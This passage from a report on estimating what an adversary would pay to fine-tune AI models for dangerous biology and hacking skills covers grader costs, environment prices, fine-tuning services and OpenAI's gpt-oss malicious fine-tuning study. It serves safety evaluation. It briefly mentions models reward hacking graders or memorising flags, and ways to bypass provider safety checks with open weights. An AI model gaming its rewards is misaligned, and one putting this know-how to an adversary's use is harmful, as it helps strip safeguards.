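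A better grader could not make up for an incomplete rubric. Gupta and Joshi report that judges who saw no rubric preferred the original model's answers to those of the model trained with the stronger grader on 78% of prompts. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. An evaluator who tests an adversary's model with a similar rubric could therefore overestimate that model's abilities.

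### Tasks with no affordable grader

For some dangerous tasks, only a physical test can show whether the model succeeded. A written plan for producing a weapon may satisfy every criterion in a rubric and still fail in the laboratory. Testing the plan would take a laboratory, materials and time, and could injure the adversary or lead the police to him, so nobody could do it for thousands of rollouts.

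A budget stated only in compute leaves out the cost of grading, which can be much larger. At the example run's prices, $5,000 of compute buys about 600,000 rollouts, but physically testing all of them at $100 each would cost about $60 million. An adversary with $100,000 for physical tests could grade 1,000 rollouts, or about 62 groups of 16, and would spend only $8 on compute. A larger compute budget would not let him grade more rollouts.

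In practice, the adversary would train on something he can grade, such as written questions on the subject, and hope that the skill carries over. The evaluator usually has to test with written questions too, as Wallace and colleagues did for the biology skills of gpt-oss. A few hundred physical tests might be enough to estimate $t$ and $f$ for a written substitute, but the estimate could go out of date as training changes the model's answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a study outside reinforcement learning in which a grader without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's.

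### A public benchmark as a free grader

At the other extreme, the questions and answer key already exist. Plesner and colleagues set aside the 198 hardest of GPQA's 448 questions, known as the Diamond subset, and trained the Qwen3 model on the other 250. GPQA is multiple-choice, so a simple text match can grade it. The model's best score on the Diamond questions rose from 54.0% to 60.0%. This was a single run, and they picked the best checkpoint using the same 198 questions, so the true gain may be smaller.

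The grader cost nothing to design and almost nothing to run. Plesner and colleagues report about 64 H100 GPU-hours for their training runs, or $217 at $3.39 an hour. But if the aim is to reward sound reasoning, the answer format raises the rollout budget. Lucky guesses make $f = 0.25$ even with a perfect key, so the squared rule gives about 1.8 times as many rollouts.

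## What it costs to build or obtain environments

GPQA needs almost no environment, because the model only has to read a question and write an answer. When a task requires the model to operate a computer, someone has to supply the computer, put the right files and programs on it, and make sure every attempt starts from the same state.

### The parts of an environment

A capture-the-flag exercise, or CTF, is a security puzzle in which the player must find a hidden string of text, the flag, on a practice system. Universities and security clubs run CTF competitions, and researchers use the same puzzles to test and train models. The table separates the builder's one-time work from the costs that recur with every rollout.

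| Part | Work done once | Cost at every rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Invent the puzzle and describe it | Tokens to read the description |
| Isolated machine | Install the operating system, the software and the hidden flag | Processor time and memory while a copy runs |
| Tools | Write the program that passes commands and output between model and machine | Tokens to read the output |
| Time limit | Choose a number | None (it caps the other costs) |
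| Reset | Write a script that restores the starting state | A few seconds of machine time |
| Success check | Write and test the comparison with the flag | Almost nothing |

The machine is usually a container, a software package that behaves like a small, isolated computer. *CTF as a Service* (2026) describes a platform that a Spanish university uses for its competitions, where one template holds the operating system, the supporting software, the running service and the flag. A trainer can start hundreds of identical copies from such a template.

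Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, stopped each attempt after 40 turns. For challenges that generate their own flags, they created a new flag for every attempt. The example run attempts each prompt 160 times. If the flag were fixed, a model that found it once could learn to write it from memory, and the success check would reward the model for doing so.

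The recurring costs are modest. In the 40-turn rollout from the compute estimates, the model writes 20,000 tokens and waits 5 seconds for each tool call. At 30 tokens a second, the container has to run for about 15 minutes. One processor core at 5 cents an hour therefore costs 1.25 cents per rollout, or $400 for 32,000 rollouts, compared with $2,260 for the same run's GPUs with full caching. A challenge that needs several connected machines would cost several times the $400.

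### What tasks and environments sell for

AI companies buy most environments under private contracts, so the public figures come from interviews and from people with a commercial interest. Barber and Denain give the fullest account, based on answers from 18 people at environment startups and AI laboratories. They wrote it for the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. They call the machine and its tools the environment, and the prompt and its grader a task. The two are usually priced separately. A replica of an office program might support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains only one.

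Other estimates come from three groups with different interests. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) wrote *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* for Mechanize, which builds environments. Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote *RL Environments and RL for Science* for SemiAnalysis, which sells research. Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin (2026) work at Amazon, and their paper *AutoGym* presents a system that generates environments automatically.

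| Item | Price | Who supplies the figure | Their interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task | $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 | A startup founder and a laboratory researcher, to Barber and Denain | The founder sells environments; the researcher's employer is a potential buyer |
| One task | At least $500, soon a few thousand | Erdil and colleagues | Their company sells expensive, hand-made tasks |
| One task written by experts | $500–$1,000 | Noronha and colleagues | A high figure makes their generator look cheaper |
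| Replica of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel | They sell analysis of the industry |
| Replica of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | One person, to Barber and Denain | Unknown |

The most credible price for a task is $200 to $2,000, because someone on the buying side confirmed that range. At those prices, the 200 tasks in the example run would cost $40,000 to $400,000, about 150 to 1,500 times the run's $264 computing cost.

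Erdil and colleagues argue that buyers should pay such prices. They assume that a rollout will soon take 500,000 tokens, that a laboratory could otherwise sell those tokens for $15 per million, and that training uses 64 rollouts per task:

$$500{,}000 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 64 = \$480$$

If the laboratory uses each task in five runs, it spends $2,400 on computing per task. A poor task wastes that money, so saving a few hundred dollars on the task makes little sense. With the 100,000-token rollouts that they considered typical in August 2025, the same calculation gives $96 per run and $480 over five runs, hence their minimum of about $500. Barber and Denain quote the $2,400 figure without stating these assumptions.

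Erdil and colleagues' argument is reasonable for a laboratory training its flagship model, but it leads to a very different conclusion for an adversary training a small one. Computing for the example run costs $1.32 per task, and even with 40 turns and the cost of the containers, the total is about $13. By the same reasoning, this adversary should buy cheap tasks and accept that some will waste computing.

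Reports of total spending are less useful for setting a budget. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (Çelebi, 2025) also reports this. At $200 to $2,000 each, that would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks, but Anthropic may not have spent the money. Kourabi and Patel write that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website replicas, which at $20,000 each comes to $2 million per hundred. Forbes estimated that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* notes that this includes many kinds of data work, and there is no separate figure for environments.

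Individual contracts are a better guide to what an adversary would pay. Barber and Denain's interviewees describe contracts of six or seven figures per quarter. Wallace and colleagues gave their adversary a budget of up to seven figures for GPU time, so one such contract could cost as much as that entire budget.

A buyer might pay much less for a shared copy of an existing environment than it would cost to build one. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a shared copy. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* explains that sellers like to offer shared copies because each additional copy costs them almost nothing. Environments also lose value as models improve, so sellers want to sell them widely and soon.

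### Public collections and benchmarks

Security challenges are unusually easy to get for free. *CTF Archive* (2025) describes a public collection of past competition challenges, which its maintainers run in containers on a teaching site at Arizona State University. Zhuo and colleagues had a language model write the container setup files for 658 of them. They repeated this three times, and 650 challenges passed the automatic checks every time.

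An experienced person can take up to an hour per challenge to do this by hand. At $100 an hour, using the language model saved up to $65,800 of labour. The larger saving came from reusing puzzles that the competition organisers had already invented and tested.

The 98% is a generous measure of yield, however, because the checks established only that the container started and its service responded. The researchers tested only a tenth of the challenges by hand. Two strong models together solved 274 of the 658, even with hints for some of them. The other 384 may be broken or too hard for those models, and in either case a pass/fail grader would have nothing to reward.

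Public collections now exist for other subjects too. Prime Intellect, a startup, runs an open Environments Hub and pays bounties for contributions, some of which turn well-known benchmarks into training environments. A benchmark already has tasks and a way to score them, and often a machine to run them on, so the conversion takes little work. But benchmarks tend to be small. The three that Zhuo and colleagues used for testing had 40 to 200 challenges each. An evaluator, unlike an adversary, also needs valid test scores, and so can't train on a benchmark and then use it to measure the result. Zhuo and colleagues removed overlapping challenges from their collection for this reason.

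Programmers' ordinary work is a much larger source. Kourabi and Patel describe how SWE-rebench, a collection of coding tasks, began with 450,000 proposed changes to open-source programs. A language model worked out how to install each program. The pipeline kept a change only if at least one test failed before it, all the failing tests passed after it, and no other test broke. These and other filters left 21,336 tasks, or 4.7%. The low yield matters little because the raw material was free and software did the filtering.

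A related method, SWE-smith, gets more tasks from each program by inserting bugs into working code and keeping those that make a test fail. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, which suggests that mined tasks are good enough for a leading laboratory. But ChinaTalk reports that sellers spend heavily on private code, so the public supply evidently doesn't cover everything buyers want.

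### Environments written by language models

A language model can also write the whole environment, including the success check. Developers of such systems report costs far below market prices.

| System | Cost per item | Checks and yield |
|---|---|---|
| *ClawEnvKit* (2026) | $0.08 per environment | 1,040 made; up to three retries, then discarded |
| *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) | $0.27 per environment | 1,118 made; 83% passed automatic checks |
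| *AutoEnv* (2025) | $4.12 per environment | People reviewed 25 of 100 themes |
| Noronha and colleagues | $2–$8 per task | 85%, 80% and 92% kept in three batches |
| *EnactToM* (2026) | $0.74 per attempt, $9.70 per accepted task | About 1 in 13 kept |

Much of the spread in cost comes from what developers count. If an attempt costs $c$ and a share $y$ of attempts prove usable, a usable task costs $c/y$. *EnactToM*, a benchmark of whether AI agents can keep track of what others know, filtered tasks strictly and so had a low yield. Thirteen attempts at $0.74 come to $9.62 per usable task, close to the reported $9.70. *GUI-GENESIS*, which imitates apps that a model operates through the screen, kept the 17% of environments that failed its checks. Dropping them would raise the cost per environment from $0.27 to $0.33.

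*CrossEnv* (2026) reports an even smaller figure, about 4,000 tokens per task, which would cost 6 cents at $15 per million tokens. It reached this figure by building 100 environments that share data and tools, and combining them into 51,566 candidate tasks. The figure covers only building the environments, not writing the final tasks or checking which ones to accept.

A task can pass every check and still be useless for training if the model already solves it. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3% and spoke of dropping a task once the rate reached about 70%. Noronha and colleagues measured difficulty by giving two models eight attempts at each task. The table shows the share of tasks that were easy for each model, meaning that its average score was at least 0.80. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes an earlier system of the same name that produced 1,000 environments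 and 10,000 tasks from a list of 100 scenario names.

| Source of the tasks | Easy for Claude Opus 4.6 | Easy for gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 66% | 40% |
| Agent World Model | 90% | 78% |
| AutoGym, lower difficulty | 55% | 26% |
| AutoGym, higher difficulty | 51% | 13% |

Someone training Claude Opus 4.6 on the Agent World Model tasks would have to generate ten tasks to get one that was not already easy for the model. With the expert-written tasks, it would take about three, which raises the cost from $500–$1,000 per task to roughly $1,500–$3,000 per task that is not already easy. An adversary training the weaker gpt-oss-120b would waste fewer tasks because they were too easy, but may waste more because they were too hard. That model's average score was below 0.30 on 70% of the higher-difficulty AutoGym tasks, and some of those may be beyond its ability.

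*Endless Terminals* (2026) filters out impossible tasks by sampling 16 attempts at each task from OpenAI's o3 and keeping only the tasks with at least one success. This adds to the cost and shows only that a strong model can do each remaining task.

Noronha and colleagues designed the system that does best in their comparison, which measured how hard the tasks were rather than how much a model learned from them. Erdil and colleagues predict that laboratories will move away from generated tasks because such tasks are less varied and give weaker reward signals. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many cloned websites are too buggy to be useful. These objections are serious, but Erdil and colleagues and the environment startups would all lose business if generated tasks worked well.

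For a small adversary, the price difference probably outweighs a moderate difference in quality. At $9.70 each, 200 generated tasks cost $1,940, compared with at least $40,000 on the market. Even if he had to discard nine out of ten generated tasks, 200 usable ones would cost $19,400, less than half the market price. The $9.70 excludes the wages of the people who designed the generator, so he also needs a published generator or the skill to write his own.

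### Spreading the cost over several models

An adversary who has built or bought an environment can use it again. Kourabi and Patel report that laboratories buy website replicas once and reuse them for future models, and Erdil and colleagues call five uses per task a conservative assumption. Suppose the environments cost $F$, one training run costs $V$, and the adversary trains $n$ models. Some tasks become too easy for each new model, so he replaces a share $d$ of them every time. The average cost per model is

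$$\frac{F+(n-1)\,d\,F}{n}+V$$

For example, if 200 tasks cost $500 each, $F$ is $100,000. For the 40-turn run with its containers, $V$ is $2,660. The 30% in the last column is only an illustration, and the true share depends on how much stronger each new model is.

| Models trained | Cost per model, no tasks replaced | Cost per model, 30% replaced each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $102,660 | $102,660 |
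| 2 | $52,660 | $67,660 |
| 5 | $22,660 | $46,660 |
| 10 | $12,660 | $39,660 |

Over five models, this adversary's average cost stays within a limit of $50,000 per model, even if he replaces 30% of his tasks each time. An evaluator who applies that limit to a single model would conclude that he can't afford the run, and would therefore underestimate what an adversary can do by reusing tasks across several models.

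If the first run fails, a second run on the same model costs $2,660, less than 3% of the first bill. If reward hacking spoils half of all runs, the total averages about $105,000, so doubling the first bill to $205,000 would overstate the cost of trying again. Moving to a new model costs $32,660 if 30% of the tasks need replacing.

### Whether existing environments count as free

Every budget has to state whether environments that already exist count as free. Zhuo and colleagues' 658 challenges could cost nothing, since anyone can download the originals, or up to $65,800 if the budget includes the labour of setting them up by hand. At the market price of a task, they would cost between $132,000 and $1.3 million. The same question came up with the biology text that O'Brien and colleagues gave their attacker for free, and it applies to the 264 practice challenges that Wallace and colleagues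 used.

Counting public environments as free is the natural choice if the budget is meant to describe what an adversary pays. But a fixed budget then buys more every year, as people publish more environments and language models get better at writing them. A model that passes an evaluation one year could fail the next year at the same budget, even with the same weights. The evaluator should therefore give the date and name the collections treated as free.

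A laboratory that tests its own model with a private environment it built for other purposes pays nothing extra, but an outsider would have to build a substitute, buy one or steal the original. If the evaluator enters zero for a $100,000 environment, a $2,660 run looks like something almost anyone could do. Entering the full price, however, assumes that the outsider trains one model and never uses the environment again.

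## What reinforcement fine-tuning services charge for

An adversary without GPUs can pay a provider to run the training. The provider's bill then replaces most of the cost formula, since one price can cover reading, writing, updating and running the grader. But some providers charge by the hour, some by the token and some for GPU time, so the same amount of money can buy very different amounts of training.

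### OpenAI's hourly rate

OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* sets the price of training o4-mini at $100 per hour of wall-clock time in the core training loop. The company's supervised fine-tuning service instead bills by the number of tokens in the training data. The clock runs while the service samples rollouts, grades them, updates the weights and tests the model on held-out validation prompts. The guide gives an example of a job that takes six hours from start to finish:

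| Stage | Minutes | Billed |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the format of the dataset | 10 | No |
| Safety checks on the dataset | 20 | No |
| Waiting for a free machine | 30 | No |
| Downloading weights and preparing data | 30 | No |
| Training | 240 | Yes |
| Safety tests on the finished model | 30 | No |

OpenAI bills four of the job's six hours at $100 an hour, so the job costs $400. Most graders add to the bill only through the time they take. If the grader is an OpenAI model, the customer also pays for its tokens at the normal price.

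When a run fails because of an error on OpenAI's side, the customer doesn't pay for the lost work. For example, if a job trains for two hours, saves a checkpoint, trains for another hour and crashes, OpenAI bills two hours, or $200. But a customer who cancels a run pays for everything up to that point, so an adversary whose model learns to trick the grader pays for the spoiled run.

In the training log from OpenAI's guide to the service, one step took 731 seconds, which costs about $20 at the hourly rate, and the model wrote about 500 answers. Each rollout therefore cost about 4 cents, and the 32,000 rollouts of the example run would take 13 hours and cost $1,300. The grader in the log was GPT-4o, which would add about $1 per step if it cost $2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million written.

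### Settings that change the bill but not the data

Two customers can upload the same file of prompts and get very different bills. The settings that matter most are:

- **Reasoning effort**, which sets how long the model thinks before it answers.
- **The compute multiplier**, which controls how much computation goes into each step. Higher values also make the model reason at greater length.
- **Validation**, which takes longer with more held-out prompts, more answers per prompt or more frequent tests.
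- **The grader**, because a reasoning model can take ten times as long to return a score as a model that answers directly.

The logged job shows how large these effects can be. It had 20 steps, and the table assumes that each took as long as the one step in the log, which included 102 seconds of validation.

| Change to the job | Billed hours | Bill, without grader tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | $406 |
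| Validation at every fifth step only | 3.6 | $361 |
| Grader ten times slower | 5.4 | $541 |
| Answers twice as long | 8.1 | $813 |

The third row assumes that the service grades 50 answers at a time, because OpenAI doesn't publish its limit. The last row assumes that every part of the step takes twice as long. All four rows use the same training prompts, but the most expensive job costs more than twice as much as the cheapest.

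Microsoft (2026), which sells its own version of the service, tells customers to expect the number of passes and the compute multiplier to affect quality most.

A bill of $400 therefore means that the training loop for o4-mini ran for four hours. At the pace in the log, that is about 9,900 rollouts, or about half as many if the answers were twice as long. An evaluator can't work out from the bill how many GPUs the service used. At $3.39 per GPU-hour, $100 would rent about 29 H100s for an hour, but OpenAI may charge more or less than the computing costs. In the log, updating took 55% of the step and sampling 31%, whereas sampling took most of the GPU-hours in the earlier estimate for rented GPUs. OpenAI may have assigned more machines to sampling, which shortens the wall-clock time without reducing the amount of computing.

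An evaluator who uses a reinforcement fine-tuning service should report the model, the hourly rate, the billed hours, the number of rollouts and their average length. This takes little effort, because OpenAI's logs record the training time and the tokens. The bill does not cover the labour of writing the prompts and the grader.

### Microsoft's spending pause

As of June 2026, Microsoft's guide to Azure OpenAI, its cloud service for OpenAI's models, stated that the service automatically pauses a reinforcement fine-tuning job when training and grading have cost $5,000 in total. The customer can then use the latest checkpoint or resume the job. If the customer resumes it, billing continues with no further limit on cost.

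This protects customers from unexpected bills, but it does not cap an adversary's budget, because the adversary can simply resume training. At OpenAI's rate of $100 an hour and the pace in the log, $5,000 buys 50 hours and about 123,000 rollouts, nearly four times the example run. An evaluator could still use $5,000 as the budget of a careless or cautious customer, as long as the report makes clear that the service will sell more.

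Microsoft also supported training GPT-5, a stronger model than o4-mini. It announced "gated" general availability in May 2026, but in June customers still had to request an invitation through their Microsoft account team. An adversary without an invitation could not buy this training at any price. These terms may have changed since.

### The end of OpenAI's service

OpenAI closed its fine-tuning platform in stages. OpenAI gives three dates:

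- **May 7, 2026:** organisations that had never run fine-tuning could no longer create jobs.
- **July 2, 2026:** organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost the ability too.
- **January 6, 2027:** the remaining customers can no longer create new jobs.

Reinforcement fine-tuning seems to have ended before the last date. OpenAI offered it only for o4-mini, and *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of models it is retiring, gave October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for both o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions. By mid-November, o4-mini was no longer listed among the upcoming shutdowns, so it had probably been shut down. OpenAI's billing guide still included the $100 rate at the end of August, but by November the company apparently no longer sold anything at that rate.

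Microsoft sets its own dates for Azure, so OpenAI's shutdown doesn't necessarily apply to Azure customers. For example, Microsoft planned to keep fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o running until March 31, 2027, while OpenAI plans to shut down the underlying model on January 14. It is unclear whether Azure customers could still train o4-mini in November 2026.

### Services that are still open

Amazon's cloud company, AWS, offers reinforcement fine-tuning through Bedrock. According to the *Amazon Bedrock* price list, as of August 2026, training gpt-oss-20b or Qwen3 32B costs $80 per hour, and storing the trained model costs $1.95 per month. AWS bills for the entire training workflow, whereas OpenAI billed only for the core loop. If the workflow includes the queue, setup and safety tests in OpenAI's example, the six-hour job would cost more with AWS ($480) than with OpenAI, even though AWS's hourly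 rate is 20% lower.

AWS sells model customisation in two other ways. SageMaker AI runs reinforcement fine-tuning for customers, who don't have to rent or manage machines. In 2026 it added models with published weights from 1.5 to about 120 billion parameters, including Qwen3 14B, a close relative of the model in the example run (*Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). AWS also sells Nova Forge, a programme for customising Amazon's own Nova models, by annual subscription, so the cost of one training run depends on how many runs the customer makes in a year.

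Thinking Machines Lab, which published the original *LoRA Without Regret*, sells a service called Tinker. It charges separate rates per million tokens for what the model reads, writes and trains on. The customer writes the training program and the grader, and Tinker supplies the machines and trains a LoRA add-on. Fireworks AI used to run the whole process for its customers, but it has removed that product and now directs them to an interface where they write the training loop themselves. It charges for this by the token, or from $8 per GPU-hour for dedicated machines. At $8, the 78 GPU-hours of the example run would cost $624, compared with $264 at the market median for rented GPUs.

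| Service | What the customer pays for | Price | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hours in the training loop, plus model-grader tokens | $100 per hour | August 2026, since withdrawn |
| Amazon Bedrock | Hours of the whole workflow, plus storage | $80 per hour | August 2026 |
| Tinker | Tokens read, written and trained on | $0.195, $0.60 and $0.44 per million for Qwen3-8B | November 2026 |
| Fireworks AI, shared machines | Tokens read, written and trained on | $1.86, $5.60 and $4.10 per million for Qwen 3.8 27B | November 2026 |
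| Fireworks AI, dedicated machines | GPU-hours | From $8 per hour | November 2026 |

### The example run, priced by the token

Per-token pricing makes the cost of a reinforcement-learning run easy to calculate, because its three parts match the reading, writing and updating terms of the cost formula. The example run reads 16 million tokens, writes 128 million and trains on 144 million. The table uses the November 2026 prices from Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*.

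| Model | Parameters | Reading | Writing | Updating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | $3 | $77 | $63 | $143 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | $5 | $108 | $106 | $219 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | $11 | $716 | $591 | $1,318 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 2.8 trillion | $96 | $3,200 | $4,608 | $7,904 |

The same 32,000 rollouts cost 55 times as much on the most expensive model as on the cheapest, and size alone doesn't explain the prices. Training gpt-oss-120b costs a sixth as much as training the smaller Qwen3.8-27B. gpt-oss-120b is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token, while Qwen3.8-27B uses all of its parameters. An evaluator who estimates the cost from the total number of parameters could therefore overestimate it many times over.

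Tinker's price for the 8-billion-parameter model is close to the cost of renting GPUs, which is about $150 if the earlier $264 estimate for a 14-billion-parameter model is scaled down by size. In *Tinker Model Pricing*, Huynh (2026) estimates that Tinker costs roughly two to four times as much as raw GPU time for small models. Huynh writes for Beam, a cloud vendor that has a reason to make Tinker look expensive. The two comparisons may also differ because the $264 estimate includes the GPU idle time of a real run. Huynh also reports that the training price for Qwen3-8B rose from $0.40 to $0.44 per million tokens on July 17, 2026, which adds about $6 to the example run.

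Tool use changes the bill more than any of this. Suppose each of the 32,000 rollouts takes 40 turns, in which the model writes 20,000 tokens and reads 60,500 new ones, as in the earlier example. Each conversation grows to 80,500 tokens, so the customer needs the long-context version of a model. The prices below are for gpt-oss-120b, which Tinker offers with a context of 128,000 tokens.

| | Example run | 40 turns, full caching |
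|---|---|---|
| Reading new text | $5 | $639 |
| Rereading text from the cache | None | $3,336 |
| Writing | $108 | $538 |
| Updating | $106 | $6,002 |
| Total | $219 | $10,515 |

Updating costs far more, partly because Tinker charges about three times as much to train this model with the long context, $2.33 per million tokens instead of $0.74. Rereading also adds a large cost. The GPU estimate assumed perfect caching, which made rereading free, but Tinker charges 20% of the normal reading price for cached text, and the model rereads 1.58 million cached tokens in every rollout.

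An adversary using Tinker would also have to write the training loop. A week of a specialist's time at $100 an hour costs $4,000, or 28 times the $143 that Tinker charges for the example run on Qwen3-8B. OpenAI's price of $1,300 for the same number of rollouts included the training software, so its service could cost less in total for somebody who only wants one run.

### Conditions that money does not cover

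A service also decides which jobs it will run. The definition of capability can include this by restricting the modifications to the set $Q$ that the provider permits:

$$C_Q(M,b)=\max_{m\in Q,\ \mathrm{cost}(m)\le b} S\big(m(M)\big)\ \le\ C(M,b)$$

A larger budget $b$ lets the adversary buy more training but does not enlarge $Q$. The restriction matters mainly for models whose weights are secret. An adversary whom Bedrock turns away can download gpt-oss-20b and train it on rented GPUs, so the checks only add some inconvenience and work. He can't do that with o4-mini or GPT-5. An evaluator inside the company can also train with the checks switched off, but then the result describes an adversary who has stolen the weights, not a customer.

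**Identity checks.** When OpenAI opened its reinforcement fine-tuning service in 2025, a customer's organisation had to verify itself with photographs of a person's identity document and face. Microsoft is stricter with GPT-5, offering access by invitation, with a person at the company deciding who gets in. Neither check adds much to the dollar cost, but both make it harder for the adversary to stay anonymous. A budget should therefore state whether the adversary is willing to identify himself.

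OpenAI screens the training data and tests the finished model and any paused snapshots for harmful output, such as instructions for illegal acts. These tests don't measure the model's skill, so they are better suited to detecting whether fine-tuning has removed refusals than whether it has increased capability.

**Limits on graders.** OpenAI's service did not accept human graders. It supported only single answers, not long exchanges with an environment, which rules out the hacking exercises in which a model works through a practice machine for 40 turns. Microsoft limits a code grader to 256 kilobytes of code and 2 gigabytes of memory, and also limits its time and network access. It has been testing graders that call an outside server, which would remove some of these limits. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible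 APIs* (2026), customers can run their own grading code on Amazon's servers. Fireworks AI goes further by letting the customer's own program calculate the reward for each sample. This permits almost any grader, including a person or a laboratory test, if the adversary can pay for it.

According to AWS's *Fine-tune Amazon Nova models with reinforcement fine-tuning*, Bedrock also accepts at most 20,000 prompts for Amazon's Nova models, but this cap does little to limit the number of rollouts.

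**Loss of access.** A provider can close an account, and this risk grows with the number of jobs. If each job has a 20% chance of getting the account closed, an adversary who needs ten jobs, including trial runs, has only an 11% chance of finishing them all ($0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$). The number of trial runs therefore matters more on a service than on rented GPUs, where a failed run costs only money.

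Providers also withdraw models and whole products. When Fireworks AI removed its managed service, it marked unfinished jobs as failed, but customers kept the models they had already trained. OpenAI's shutdown also removed customers' fine-tuned versions of o4-mini, whose weights they had never held. Tinker retired Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B in June 2026, so nobody can repeat an experiment on those models there, although their weights remain public. An evaluator who states a budget for a service should give the date on which the service was available, since $1,300 bought 32,000 rollouts of o4-mini in August 2026 but probably none by November.

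## How published studies have stated the adversary's budget

Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary who could use up to seven figures in GPU time to modify gpt-oss, but they did not publish what their own training runs cost. Other studies of malicious fine-tuning report only one or two of the quantities that determine a run's cost, such as the number of steps, and the reader has to guess the rest.

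### The adversary in OpenAI's gpt-oss study

Developers who publish model weights have usually estimated the potential for misuse by measuring how often the released model refuses unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues object that this tests the wrong model, because a determined attacker would fine-tune the weights first.

Their adversary can do a lot of further training but lacks the expertise and computing power to train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

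His seven-figure budget for GPU time could be anywhere from $1 million to $9.9 million, and the upper end conflicts with that assumption. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the original training run took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. That would cost $7.1 million at $3.39 per GPU-hour, or $3.6 million at the $1.70 that SemiAnalysis reports for one-year contracts in October 2025. An adversary near the top of the range could pay for the computing in the original run, though he would still lack the data and the skill. The assumptions fit together better if he has about $1 million, which buys 14% of the original computing at $3.39 an hour.

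A budget stated in money also understates this adversary's resources. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss with the software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, and outsiders can't buy that software.

### The biology run

For biology, they continued training a near-final copy of the model by reinforcement learning while it used a web browser, because OpenAI had found that browsing substantially improves scores on biology tests. The training material included public question sets, private sets that OpenAI had built partly with outside biologists, synthetic exercises in finding mistakes in lab protocols, and the browsing tasks used to train Deep Research, OpenAI's research agent. Wallace and colleagues say that assembling some of this material probably takes more expertise than a novice has.

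The table compares the trained model with human experts, with OpenAI's o3, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The o3 model served as a reference point because OpenAI had judged it to be below its "High" risk level.

| Test | Expert score | Compared with experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on biological threats | About 20% | Better | Worse | Within noise of all three |
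| Practical know-how, multiple choice | 80% | Worse | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | Worse | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Worse | Worse | Significantly better |

On four further tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the trained model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek with browsing. Asking the model the same question many times and taking the most common answer didn't raise its scores.

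Wallace and colleagues spent a modification budget on gpt-oss but none on the rival open models, so they compared $C(\text{gpt-oss}, b)$ with $C(\text{rival}, 0)$. They acknowledge that this underestimates the rivals' worst case. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to the risk, which is the safer error for a developer deciding on a release. In the ICLR 2026 version of the paper, they conclude that the net new harm from the release is limited.

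### The security run

The security run used 264 challenges, which were school-level, university-level or uncategorised. In each attempt, the model worked in a container with a terminal and also had a web browser that blocked sites with published solutions. It did not try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Wallace and colleagues used Cybench, a separate public benchmark, to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

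Training brought only a small gain on the professional challenges, where the model card puts the trained model's score 3 points below o3's. The score is the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds, which OpenAI estimated from 16 attempts per challenge. On the five simulated networks, Wallace and colleagues report some success with hints, but the model card reports none.

They also tried supervised fine-tuning. An internal model that preceded o3 attempted some of the training challenges, and they trained gpt-oss on its successful attempts. In another version, gpt-oss first reworded the demonstrations in its own style. Neither version helped. Letting the model propose several next commands and choose the best one helped only a little. None of the alternatives to reinforcement learning added more than four percentage points.

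Repeated attempts could help more, but only in large numbers. Wallace and colleagues estimated the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts with the curve

$$\text{pass}(k)=1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

Here $p$ is the success rate of one attempt, and $\alpha$ allows for attempts that tend to fail together. If the attempts were independent, $\alpha$ would be 1. The fitted curve reaches 75% on the professional challenges after 367 attempts, although this is an extrapolation. At Tinker's November 2026 prices, sampling a 40-turn rollout from gpt-oss-120b costs about 14 cents, so 367 attempts would cost about $52 per challenge. An adversary who can test attacks privately could easily afford that, but Wallace and colleagues point out that one who has to try them on a live system would risk detection.

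### What the study leaves out

Wallace and colleagues state the assumed budget, the kinds of data, the number of security challenges, the tools and the tests. They also state that the model used its highest reasoning effort throughout. They don't report:

- the number of rollouts, their length, or the number of passes;
- the number of training steps (the caption of one plot of the biology run notes that its horizontal axis is linear in steps, but gives no count);
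- the GPU-hours or dollars they spent;
- the cost of the data, the environments and the specialists' time;
- the number of runs they tried, apart from a remark that refusal removal took "mild" tuning.

They say they share only high-level details to avoid helping adversaries. This is a good reason to withhold the data and the reward design, but an attacker would learn very little from the total GPU-hours.

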